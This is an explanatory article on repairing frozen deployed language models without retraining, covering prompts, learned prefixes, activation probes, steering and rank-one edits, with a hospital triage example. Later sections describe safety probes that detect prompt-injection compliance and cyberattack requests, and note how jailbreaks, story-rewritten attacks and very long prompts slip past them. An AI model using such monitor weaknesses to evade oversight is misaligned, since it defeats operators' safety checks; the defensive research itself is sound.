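# Intervening on frozen deployed language models without retraining

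## Models that cannot be retrained, and where one can intervene

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Most organisations that use such a model never train it. A *frozen model* is a trained model whose operator cannot or will not train it further. To fix a fault in a frozen model, the operator has to look for a *patch*, which is a change that alters how the system behaves without retraining the model. Some patches check the model's answers from outside. Others intervene in its computations while it runs, or change a small part of the weights by direct calculation.

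A hypothetical mid-sized hospital runs a downloaded model on its own machines to sort patients' messages by urgency, and after some weeks staff notice that it misses some emergencies. The hospital's circumstances are ordinary. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects what Chinese hospitals announced about DeepSeek-R1, a model with freely downloadable weights, in the two months after its release in January 2025. All ten of the regional and smaller hospitals in the survey ran it locally. Most used a reduced version, which costs perhaps 100,000 to 1,000,000 yuan a year to run, compared with 2 million or more for the full one, and several had done no medical tuning. Lv and colleagues point to limited money and poor local data as reasons.

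Retraining is within reach for some hospitals. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* lists the low cost of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) among the advantages of these models. But besides paying for computing, a hospital would need messages with reliable labels, which take doctors' time to produce. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians label each of 400 cases just to test a model on this kind of triage. After any retraining, someone also has to check that the model still does everything else it did before.

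Other operators use a model through a provider's API. They don't have the weights, so they can train the model only if the provider allows it. OpenAI, for example, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

Operators of certified systems may hesitate to retrain a model even when they have the weights and the data, because approval applies to a particular version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restricts its draft guidance on machine learning to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. Under Recital 128 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment whenever a change may affect its compliance. In the US, under the FDA's *Marketing Submission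 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a medical device manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new submission each time. Neither the recital nor the FDA guidance is limited to retraining, so both could also apply to a patch, and an operator who patches a model to avoid the paperwork may still have to do it.

The final case is developers, who have everything they need to retrain but whose model is in use. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *vLLM Hook v1* that taking a live model down for retraining would cause "catastrophic disruption to dependent users", and that providers therefore need patches they can apply while the model runs. A developer's patch only has to last until the next release.

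### What happens inside the model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that training consists largely of practice at this prediction task. If the model has learned anything about medicine, for example, it did so because that helped with prediction.

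Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the small Alibaba model that Basu and colleagues tested, gives an idea of the sizes. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers. The vector then passes through 28 *layers*, and each layer computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ is that layer's update. The layer computes the update by multiplying the vector by *weight matrices* (large tables of weights), with some non-linear steps in between. It also uses the vectors at earlier positions, so a "not" early in a sentence can affect how the model processes a later word. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

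Networks of this design are called transformers, and the running vector $h$ is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it. *Talking Heads* traces a case of this in two models, where some layers write information into a small part of the stream and later layers read it. A change at one layer can therefore affect everything computed after it.

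The weights are the same for every user and request until somebody changes the file. *Activations*, the residual stream and other vectors the model computes during a run, depend on the text and last only for that run. This difference explains most of what follows about access and reversibility.

None of the 3,584 numbers needs to mean anything by itself. Activations are useful for repair because a property can correspond to a *direction*, some fixed combination of all the numbers. In older models of word meaning, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. Given such a direction $v$, one can measure the property by computing $v \cdot h$, which is large when the activations $h$ point that way. One can also try to change the property by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets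 the size of the change. The hospital would hope to find a direction that tracks whether a message describes an emergency.

Intervening on a model's internal features sometimes works surprisingly well. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

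It does not work for every property, though. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list properties that models represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. They also describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Simple classifiers on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. So a direction may exist but not match the property as a person would first phrase it. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims about directions are well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the property and dataset. If that's right, the hospital can't reuse an "emergency" direction from a study of another model.

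Another problem is that a model has to represent many more properties than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does this by using directions that overlap. Pushing along one direction would therefore also shift others slightly.

### Four places to act

The hospital can put a *monitor* around the model to check messages and answers and raise an alarm. It can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. It can use *activation steering*, which changes the activations during a run, usually by adding a vector. Or it can make a *rank-one edit*, a small calculated change to one weight matrix. Other options include rewriting the prompt, which anyone can do, and adjusting the final token scores, which *Steering Language Models Before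 They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) does to control things like politeness and reading level.

Which of these an operator can use depends on what it can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes *black-box* access (send inputs, see outputs), *grey-box* access (some internals, such as activations or token probabilities) and *white-box* access (everything, including the weights). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently. Its typical grey-box party is a firm that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but none of the model's internals, and its white-box access includes the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate category, which suits the hospital better because it can inspect every weight in its model but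 has never seen the training data.

Having the weights is not quite enough either. Many operators run models on vLLM, an open-source program for serving them efficiently. Ko and colleagues point out that vLLM as it stands gives no way to read or alter activations, and they provide a plug-in that does both.

| Patch | Access needed | Detects or corrects | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on inputs and outputs | Black-box | Detects | At once |
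| Probe | Grey-box: activations from at least one layer | Detects | At once; the model's answers never depended on it |
| Activation steering | Ability to alter activations during a run | Meant to correct | At once, even for a single request |
| Rank-one edit | White-box: read and change the weights | Meant to correct | Restore the old matrix; until then the edit affects every request |

A customer behind an interface is usually confined to the first row and the prompt. The hospital can try all four.

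A monitor or a probe can detect that a model's answer is probably wrong, but it can't make the model give a right one. After the alarm, a nurse might read the message or the system might withhold the answer. This may serve the patient just as well as a correction, but every alarm takes staff time, including the false ones. Steering and editing could save that labour by correcting the answer directly, but unlike a probe, they can spoil answers that were right. A model can also be hard to correct even when its activations reveal the emergency. Basu and colleagues found that a probe separated hazards from harmless cases very well, but after every attempt at correction, the model still missed most of the hazards it had missed before.

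The rank-one edit needs a word of defence, because it does change the weights of a model that is supposed to be frozen. It replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

where $u$ is a column vector and $v^{\top}$ a row vector. If $W$ has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, it holds about 12.8 million numbers, and the 7,168 numbers in $u$ and $v$ determine the whole change. The operator works them out for one specific fault, adds the product once and leaves every other matrix alone. Nobody runs the model through a body of training examples and lets all its weights drift, which is what the hospital could not afford. The line is not perfectly sharp, as finding the vectors can involve a short optimisation of its own. Calling this repair without retraining is reasonable for an operator short of data and computing power. It's less comfortable for a certified system, since the edited file is no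 longer the one the regulator approved.

An edit is also the slowest of the four to undo. An operator who kept the original file or a copy of the old matrix can reload it, which is much simpler than the methods below. For an operator who kept neither, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to restore the original outputs from the edited weights alone, with high accuracy. Removing only some of the edits is harder. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports good results on models with 100 edited facts, removing either one or 50 at a time.

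An edited model runs at the same speed as the original and needs no special serving software, because the new matrix has the same shape as the old one. Steering needs a program that can alter activations on every run.

### Counting the errors

A triage model can make two kinds of error, and a patch that reduces one often increases the other. The *false negative rate* is the share of real emergencies the model misses, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. In the test by Basu and colleagues, 144 of the 400 cases were hazards. Qwen missed 79 of them, a false negative rate of 55%, and flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 16%.

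Probes and many monitors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator chooses a *threshold* above which the score raises an alarm. Suppose a probe gives two emergencies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses one emergency and flags one harmless message. At 0.3, it catches both emergencies but still flags that harmless message. At 0.7, it flags no harmless messages but misses the emergency that scored 0.4.

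*AUROC*, which doesn't require a fixed threshold, is the chance that a random emergency scores higher than a random harmless message. In the example, the emergency scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The best probe that Basu and colleagues trained on Qwen's activations reached an AUROC of 0.982. They compare this with the 45% of hazards that the model itself caught and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures can't be meaningfully subtracted, because the 45% depends on the model's implicit threshold for flagging a hazard and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The test set may also have made the task easier for the probe. Half the cases were vignettes written by a physician, 132 of them hazards, and half were real patient messages, only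 12 of them hazards. A classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would score about 0.83. The probe scores well above that, so it has probably found something about hazards, though perhaps less than 0.982 suggests.

The rarity of hazards also matters, and none of these rates reflects it. Of the 200 real messages, 188 were harmless and 12 were hazards. Qwen wrongly flagged 18 of the harmless messages, a false positive rate below 10%, and caught 3 of the hazards. Even with that low rate, 18 of its 21 alarms were false, and a nurse who reviewed every alarm would still miss the other nine hazards.

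The number of misses depends on how the answers are scored. Basu and colleagues used a program to search each answer for phrases that signalled urgency, but it failed to flag advice in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better program raised Qwen's measured detection rate on the same cases from 45% to 73%.

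## Specifying the fault and trying a prompt first

The hospital's staff complain that the model misses some emergencies. Before anyone can repair this, the hospital needs to specify which messages trigger the fault, what the model should output instead, how often it goes wrong, and what must not change. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on repairing models that write code, defines a repair as a change that corrects a specified failure and preserves unrelated behaviour.

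The first two parts can take the form of a rule, "if condition, then consequence", as Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. One of their rules, for a model that rates restaurant reviews, was that if a review describes food as "bomb", the food is good. The rule should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant. The hospital's rule might be that if a message describes a symptom on its list for same-day care, the model should label the message urgent. A written list helps because nurses may disagree about what counts as an emergency.

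The frequency of misses is harder to establish, because staff only complain about the ones they notice. To count the others, somebody has to read messages that the model labelled routine. Going by the real messages in the test by Basu and colleagues, a reviewer would have to read about 20 messages labelled routine to find one miss.

Counting can also narrow down the trigger. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff then counted particular words and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). They later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The model also mentioned other creatures more often, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, so a patch against mentioning any animal would have spoiled some good answers.

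### Four kinds of fault

The model may have a *wrong fact*, such as an old number for the hospital's emergency line. The operator can put the right number in the prompt, or have software look up relevant documents and add them. The operator could also try a rank-one edit, because ROME, the best-known method of this type, is designed to change individual facts.

The hospital's fault is more likely a *missed judgement*, where the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it. One check is to ask the model whether sudden weakness on one side of the body is an emergency. If it answers correctly but labels a message describing that symptom as routine, there is no wrong fact to replace. In that case, the candidates are a prompt that makes the model check for danger signs, a probe that detects them in the activations, and perhaps steering. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports results for steering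 and rank-one edits on a related fault, where models fail on a question after a harmless rewording. Steering recovered between 5% and 12% of the failures, depending on the model. Rank-one edits to Qwen made its results slightly worse, and most of the edited samples were malformed.

An *unwanted habit*, like the goblins, shows up across many unrelated topics. A prompt or a steering vector suits it because both act on every answer. A *harmful output* is text that the model should not produce for anyone, such as instructions for a crime. A monitor is an obvious candidate because it can block the text whatever caused it, and a prompt or a learned prefix can make the model refuse. These labels depend on what is wrong with the text, not on how much damage it does. A missed emergency can kill someone, but a monitor for dangerous content would not flag the word "routine".

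### Test cases to collect before the repair

The hospital should collect its test cases first, so that the choice of patch can't influence them. It needs five sets:

| Set | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | Emergencies of the kind the model misses | Whether the patch works at all |
| Rephrasings | The same emergencies misspelt, or described by a relative | Generality |
| Near misses | A patient whose chest pain went away last year and who wants to cancel an appointment | Locality close to the fault |
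| Unrelated tasks | Summarising a letter | Locality elsewhere |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Messages from another clinic or in another language | Effect of distribution shift |

*Generality* is how well a patch carries over to rephrased or related inputs within its intended scope. *Locality* is how well it preserves behaviour outside that scope. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a patch was built on and those it receives in use.

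Tests of a prompt should include near misses, which are inputs that resemble the fault but that the prompt should not affect. Murty and colleagues tested the rule that food described as weird makes a review negative, and included sentences such as "The waiter was weird" and "The tacos were not weird", where the rule should do nothing. Putting the rule in front of the sentence raised accuracy on the cases it covered from 50% to 69%, but also changed 36% of the predictions that should have stayed the same. In a similar test on real restaurant reviews, under 2% of such predictions changed. Real reviews seldom contain near misses, so a test on those alone would have hidden the problem. The model was a small one that the researchers had trained to classify reviews, and current models probably handle such instructions better.

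For the faulty cases, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests taking consecutive real cases, which include the ambiguous ones that textbook examples leave out. It also warns against giving the model information from later in a patient's care. For example, if a test record mentions antibiotics, a model detecting sepsis gets a hint it wouldn't have in real use.

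The hospital's unfamiliar inputs should include every language its patients write in. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports that six models all gave competent clinical answers in English, but the smaller ones were unreliable in the second language tested. The study covered only 128 responses and one pair of languages.

The size of the test set matters too. If a patched model catches all 30 emergencies in a test set, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a model that misses one emergency in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

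### Why the cases used for building can't judge the patch

Someone who tries ten prompts on the same 50 messages and keeps the best has partly picked the one that happened to suit those messages. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much this can inflate a score. They had one model rewrite the prompt for another, whose task was to decide whether statements counted as hearsay under US law. The original prompt got 44 of 64 test statements right, and a prompt rewritten without the test statements got 47. When the rewriting model was given those statements and their answers, the score rose to 61, or 95%, so access to the test accounted for 14 of the 17 additional correct answers.

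The effect is weaker but still present when the test cases only help to choose between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that tied on 24 development cases, with 16 correct each, and then differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 new ones. So the hospital needs one set of messages for writing the patch, another for choosing between versions, and a third for a single final test. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) adds that the sets should not share hidden links such as patients or sites, so two messages from the same patient belong in the same set. If someone tunes a patch on the final set, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends treating that set as compromised and finding a new one.

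Even a clean test set can mislead if the hospital only looks at the total score. Mitra and Mahmud count the answers that a new prompt fixes, $R$, and those it breaks, $G$. The net change is $R - G$, and they call $R + G$ churn. In one of their hearsay runs, accuracy on the cases used to choose the prompt rose from 76% to 96%. On 49 new cases, the prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, for a net gain of one. In triage, the six broken answers might be emergencies that the model used to catch. Some churn is noise. When they ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 questions, one outcome changed, so it makes sense to run the unpatched model twice as well.

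### Changing the system prompt

The cheapest patch is a new *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The operator can undo the change immediately. Mitra and Mahmud spent between $0.21 and $4.80 per combination of task and model on three rounds of automatic prompt rewriting.

Specific procedures seem to help more than general encouragement. In the same study, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 18 to 28 out of 42 when a prompt told it to list every constraint in a request, plan an answer and check it. The prompt corrected 12 answers and made two correct ones wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that telling models to follow instructions better did not help, and that some prompts assigning a persona made them less reliable. The hospital might therefore tell its model to list the symptoms in each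 message and compare them with the same-day list before choosing a label.

A prompt leaves the cause of the fault in place. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward for the Nerdy personality, so the company added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. Prompts may also fail to suppress a habit completely. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's published system prompts made some unwanted behaviours in Claude much rarer but did not eliminate them.

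Safety instructions may be weaker still. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared activations with and without 20 system prompts. Averaged over 14 models, prompts that assigned a persona clearly changed the activations in 50% of layers, but safety prompts did so in only 7%, about the same as near-empty prompts. They conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. However, the 100 test questions were ordinary questions about facts, reasoning and writing, where a safety instruction should change very little. The result could equally indicate good locality, and repeating the test with harmful requests would help decide between the two explanations.

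A tuned prompt is also specific to the model it was tuned for. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the untuned prompt they started from. Still, a good prompt takes so little effort that any other patch, including steering, should have to outperform it.

### Training a prefix

A *learned prefix* works like a system prompt but is made of vectors instead of words. The operator trains this short series of vectors directly and places it in front of every input. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use a prefix of 50 vectors to repair safety faults, a method they call safety policy patching. In Llama-2-7B each vector holds 4,096 numbers, so the prefix adds 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

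The training needs a safer *reference model* to imitate. To reduce toxic language, Arif and colleagues used public, detoxified versions of the models they were patching. They start the prefix from the vectors for a short safety instruction and then train it in two stages. In the first, the reference model writes an answer $y$ to each training prompt $x$, and they adjust the prefix $P$ to make the frozen model more likely to produce that answer. This means minimising

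$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the frozen model gives to the next token. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers: a safe one from the reference model, $y_w$, and a toxic one from the original model, $y_l$. They keep only pairs in which a toxicity classifier finds a clear difference, and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid P,x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid P,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

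The term in brackets measures how much more the prefix favours the safe answer than the toxic one. The function $\sigma$ converts this difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The first stage alone produced fluent but still toxic text, while the second alone reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

Both stages need gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the prefix would change the quantity being minimised. The model's own weights stay fixed, but computing the gradients requires working backwards through all of its layers, so the operator needs the weights and more memory than it takes to run the model. During training, only the reference model can be treated as a black box, although Arif and colleagues describe the method as friendly to black-box use. A customer with only API access could not train a prefix,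 and could use one only if the provider accepted vectors in place of text. An operator with the weights needs modest amounts of data and computing time. The toxicity prefix took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor.

To test it, they generated five continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

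| Model | Unpatched | Safety prompt | Learned prefix | Reference model | MMLU before and after prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0%, 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4%, 44.0% |

The prefix did far better than the prompt, but the prompt was only "Generate safe responses," and a more detailed one might have done better. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 25 continuations per prompt, the patched Llama-2 has a toxic rate of 12.5% in one of the paper's tests and 43% in another, though both are far below the unpatched rate. Aya-23 lost more than five points on MMLU, so a prefix can also make a model worse at other tasks.

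Arif and colleagues found that prefixes reduced the share of 320 harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer from about 70% to zero in three models, while a safety prompt left it between 28% and 57%. But they did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a model that refused everything would also score zero.

Their sample outputs give some reason to worry about this. They trained another prefix to remove gender stereotypes, then gave the patched model one prompt about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The model continued both with the same sentences about a sociable person who enjoys travelling, which contained no gendered words but were also unrelated to either prompt.

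Prefixes also interfere with each other. When Arif and colleagues averaged the toxicity and bias prefixes, every test prompt again produced toxic text. Training one prefix on both problems in turn, with some of the earlier examples mixed in, lowered the toxic rate to 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity prefix alone. Adding refusal of harmful requests as a third goal raised the rate to 85%.

The hospital's main obstacle is that it needs a reference model better at triage than its own. If it could run such a model, it would have little reason to patch the old one. A better model might be available only through an API, and the hospital might not be allowed to send patient data to it. In that case, the hospital could send invented messages and train a prefix on the answers, but it would still have to check that the prefix works on real messages.

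## Training a probe and using it as a classifier

Unlike a learned prefix, which needs a better model to imitate, a probe needs only labelled examples. Running it adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The hospital could train a probe to recognise emergencies, and raise an alarm when the probe indicates an emergency but the model labels the message routine. To build the probe, the hospital has to collect examples, record activations, pool them over the tokens, fit a classifier and set a threshold.

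### Collecting examples and recording activations

Each example is a message with a label, $y = 1$ for an emergency and $y = 0$ for anything else. Operators who lack real examples often ask another language model to write some. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, but particular words in the first batch revealed the label. They then had it invent situations before writing varied messages about each, and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove the remaining clues. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probe further.

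The number of examples needed depends on the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110–170 examples, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 350 or more. The difference came mostly from how well the probes generalized to kinds of conversation they weren't trained on. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the others, while an instruction-following probe reached 0.80. The hospital can test whether a probe trained on messages about chest pain also detects strokes. If it doesn't, it needs examples of both.

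The operator then runs every example through the frozen model and saves the activations at one layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by comparing layers on held-out parts of their data. The exact layer may not matter much on average. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that two late layers of Llama-3.1-8B gave accuracies of 82.3% and 81.8% at detecting malicious prompts, though the best layer varied by dataset.

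### Pooling over tokens and fitting the classifier

A message of $n$ tokens produces $n$ vectors at the chosen layer, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but the probe has to give a single score. A *mean-pooled linear probe* scores each token and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j, \qquad p = \sigma(f + b)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ again converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the vectors first and scoring the average gives the same answer, but *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring each token separately lets staff see which words raised the score. The average should cover only the patient's message, since a long system prompt would add the same irrelevant tokens every time.

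Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over the labelled examples. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part keeps the weights small, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly. Without it, 3,584 weights could separate a few hundred training examples perfectly almost regardless of how someone had labelled them, and the probe would then do badly on new messages. Standard software does this fitting on an ordinary computer.

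Averaging works badly when only a small part of a long text matters. Suppose each token in a harmful 50-token passage scores +4 and every other token scores −1. The average is +1.5 in a text of 100 tokens, but −0.975 in a text of 10,000 tokens, which is almost the same as the −1 average of a text with no harmful passage.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, because harmless text can't lower the maximum. But a long text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time. For a harmless text of 900,000 tokens, that rises to 59%.

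A compromise is to average over short windows, so that one stray token can't raise an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 16 tokens in Anthropic's probes for dangerous content. But a few technical terms can still dominate the score, and a biologist's legitimate question may contain the same terms as a request for help with a weapon. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so that several parts of the text have to score high. Together with a penalty on uneven scores in harmless training texts, this raised the detection rate at 1% false positives by about 36% over earlier probes of this type.

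A probe can also use only the last token, whose activations can draw on everything before it. The evidence is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently performed badly. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token beat the maximum in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, and did about as well as the mean. That comparison put the maximum at a disadvantage, because it applied a direction fitted on last tokens to every token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental topics and the maximum best for social and governance topics. The hospital should probably try several methods on its development messages.

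### Setting the threshold

As with choosing between prompts, the operator needs a large enough separate set of messages to choose the threshold. Suppose the hospital wants to flag at most 5% of harmless messages and sets the threshold at the highest score among its spare harmless messages. If the true false positive rate at some threshold were 5%, the probability that 59 independent harmless messages would all score below it would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The hospital therefore needs at least 59 messages to be 95% confident of meeting its limit, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The same formula gives 598 messages for a limit of 0.5%. Meeting the limit does not guarantee that the probe will catch many emergencies.

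Gao tested this on an AI agent that uses software tools and sometimes finds malicious instructions hidden in what a tool returns. Each probe predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. The main probe's threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate, but the rate in the test was 18.7%, probably because the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold.

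Part of the difficulty was that the agent attempted each task up to ten times, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. At a 5% false alarm rate per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The hospital likewise has to decide whether to count false alarms per message or per patient, since some patients write often. It will also need to recheck the threshold after any change to the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates can shift the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly changes.

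### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The task is difficult because attacks resemble legitimate security work. In the paper's data, asking how to carry out a particular attack on a database counts as harmful, but asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 does not.

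The probes were trained on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. The test data deliberately differed from the training data. The four harmless test sets were ordinary coding requests, security questions that look like attacks, longer conversations about security, and coding prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens because they included whole code repositories. The five harmful sets were short attacks, attacks inserted into very long code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

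Kramár and colleagues set thresholds and ranked the classifiers using a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, because attacks are very rare. They chose each threshold on separate validation prompts, all of which were short.

Besides the mean-pooled linear probe, they tested several more complex designs. An *attention probe* first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$, and then computes

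$$f = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot y_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot y_k)}$$

The learned vectors $v$ and $q$ determine each token's score and weight, respectively. The probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. A *MultiMax* probe drops the weights and takes the highest token score for each head. The design the researchers selected for further experiments, the *max of rolling means*, computes an attention-weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They also searched through about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation prompts.

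| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
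| Max of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 38.14% |

The mean-pooled probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks, as one would expect from an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but not enough in long texts. If 50 harmful tokens each count 150 times as much as a harmless one, they make up about 89% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and under 1% in a text of 900,000. MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, even though it had trained only on short ones.

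Training on long prompts also works, as the second row shows, but the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. Moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. A hospital whose patients write short messages can avoid this problem.

The linear probe might have done somewhat better with other training settings. On a set of unrelated tasks, linear probes trained with the same set-up had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues think the gap arose because they had tuned their settings for larger probes. That could explain some of the missed jailbreaks, but averaging would still dilute a short passage even with better settings.

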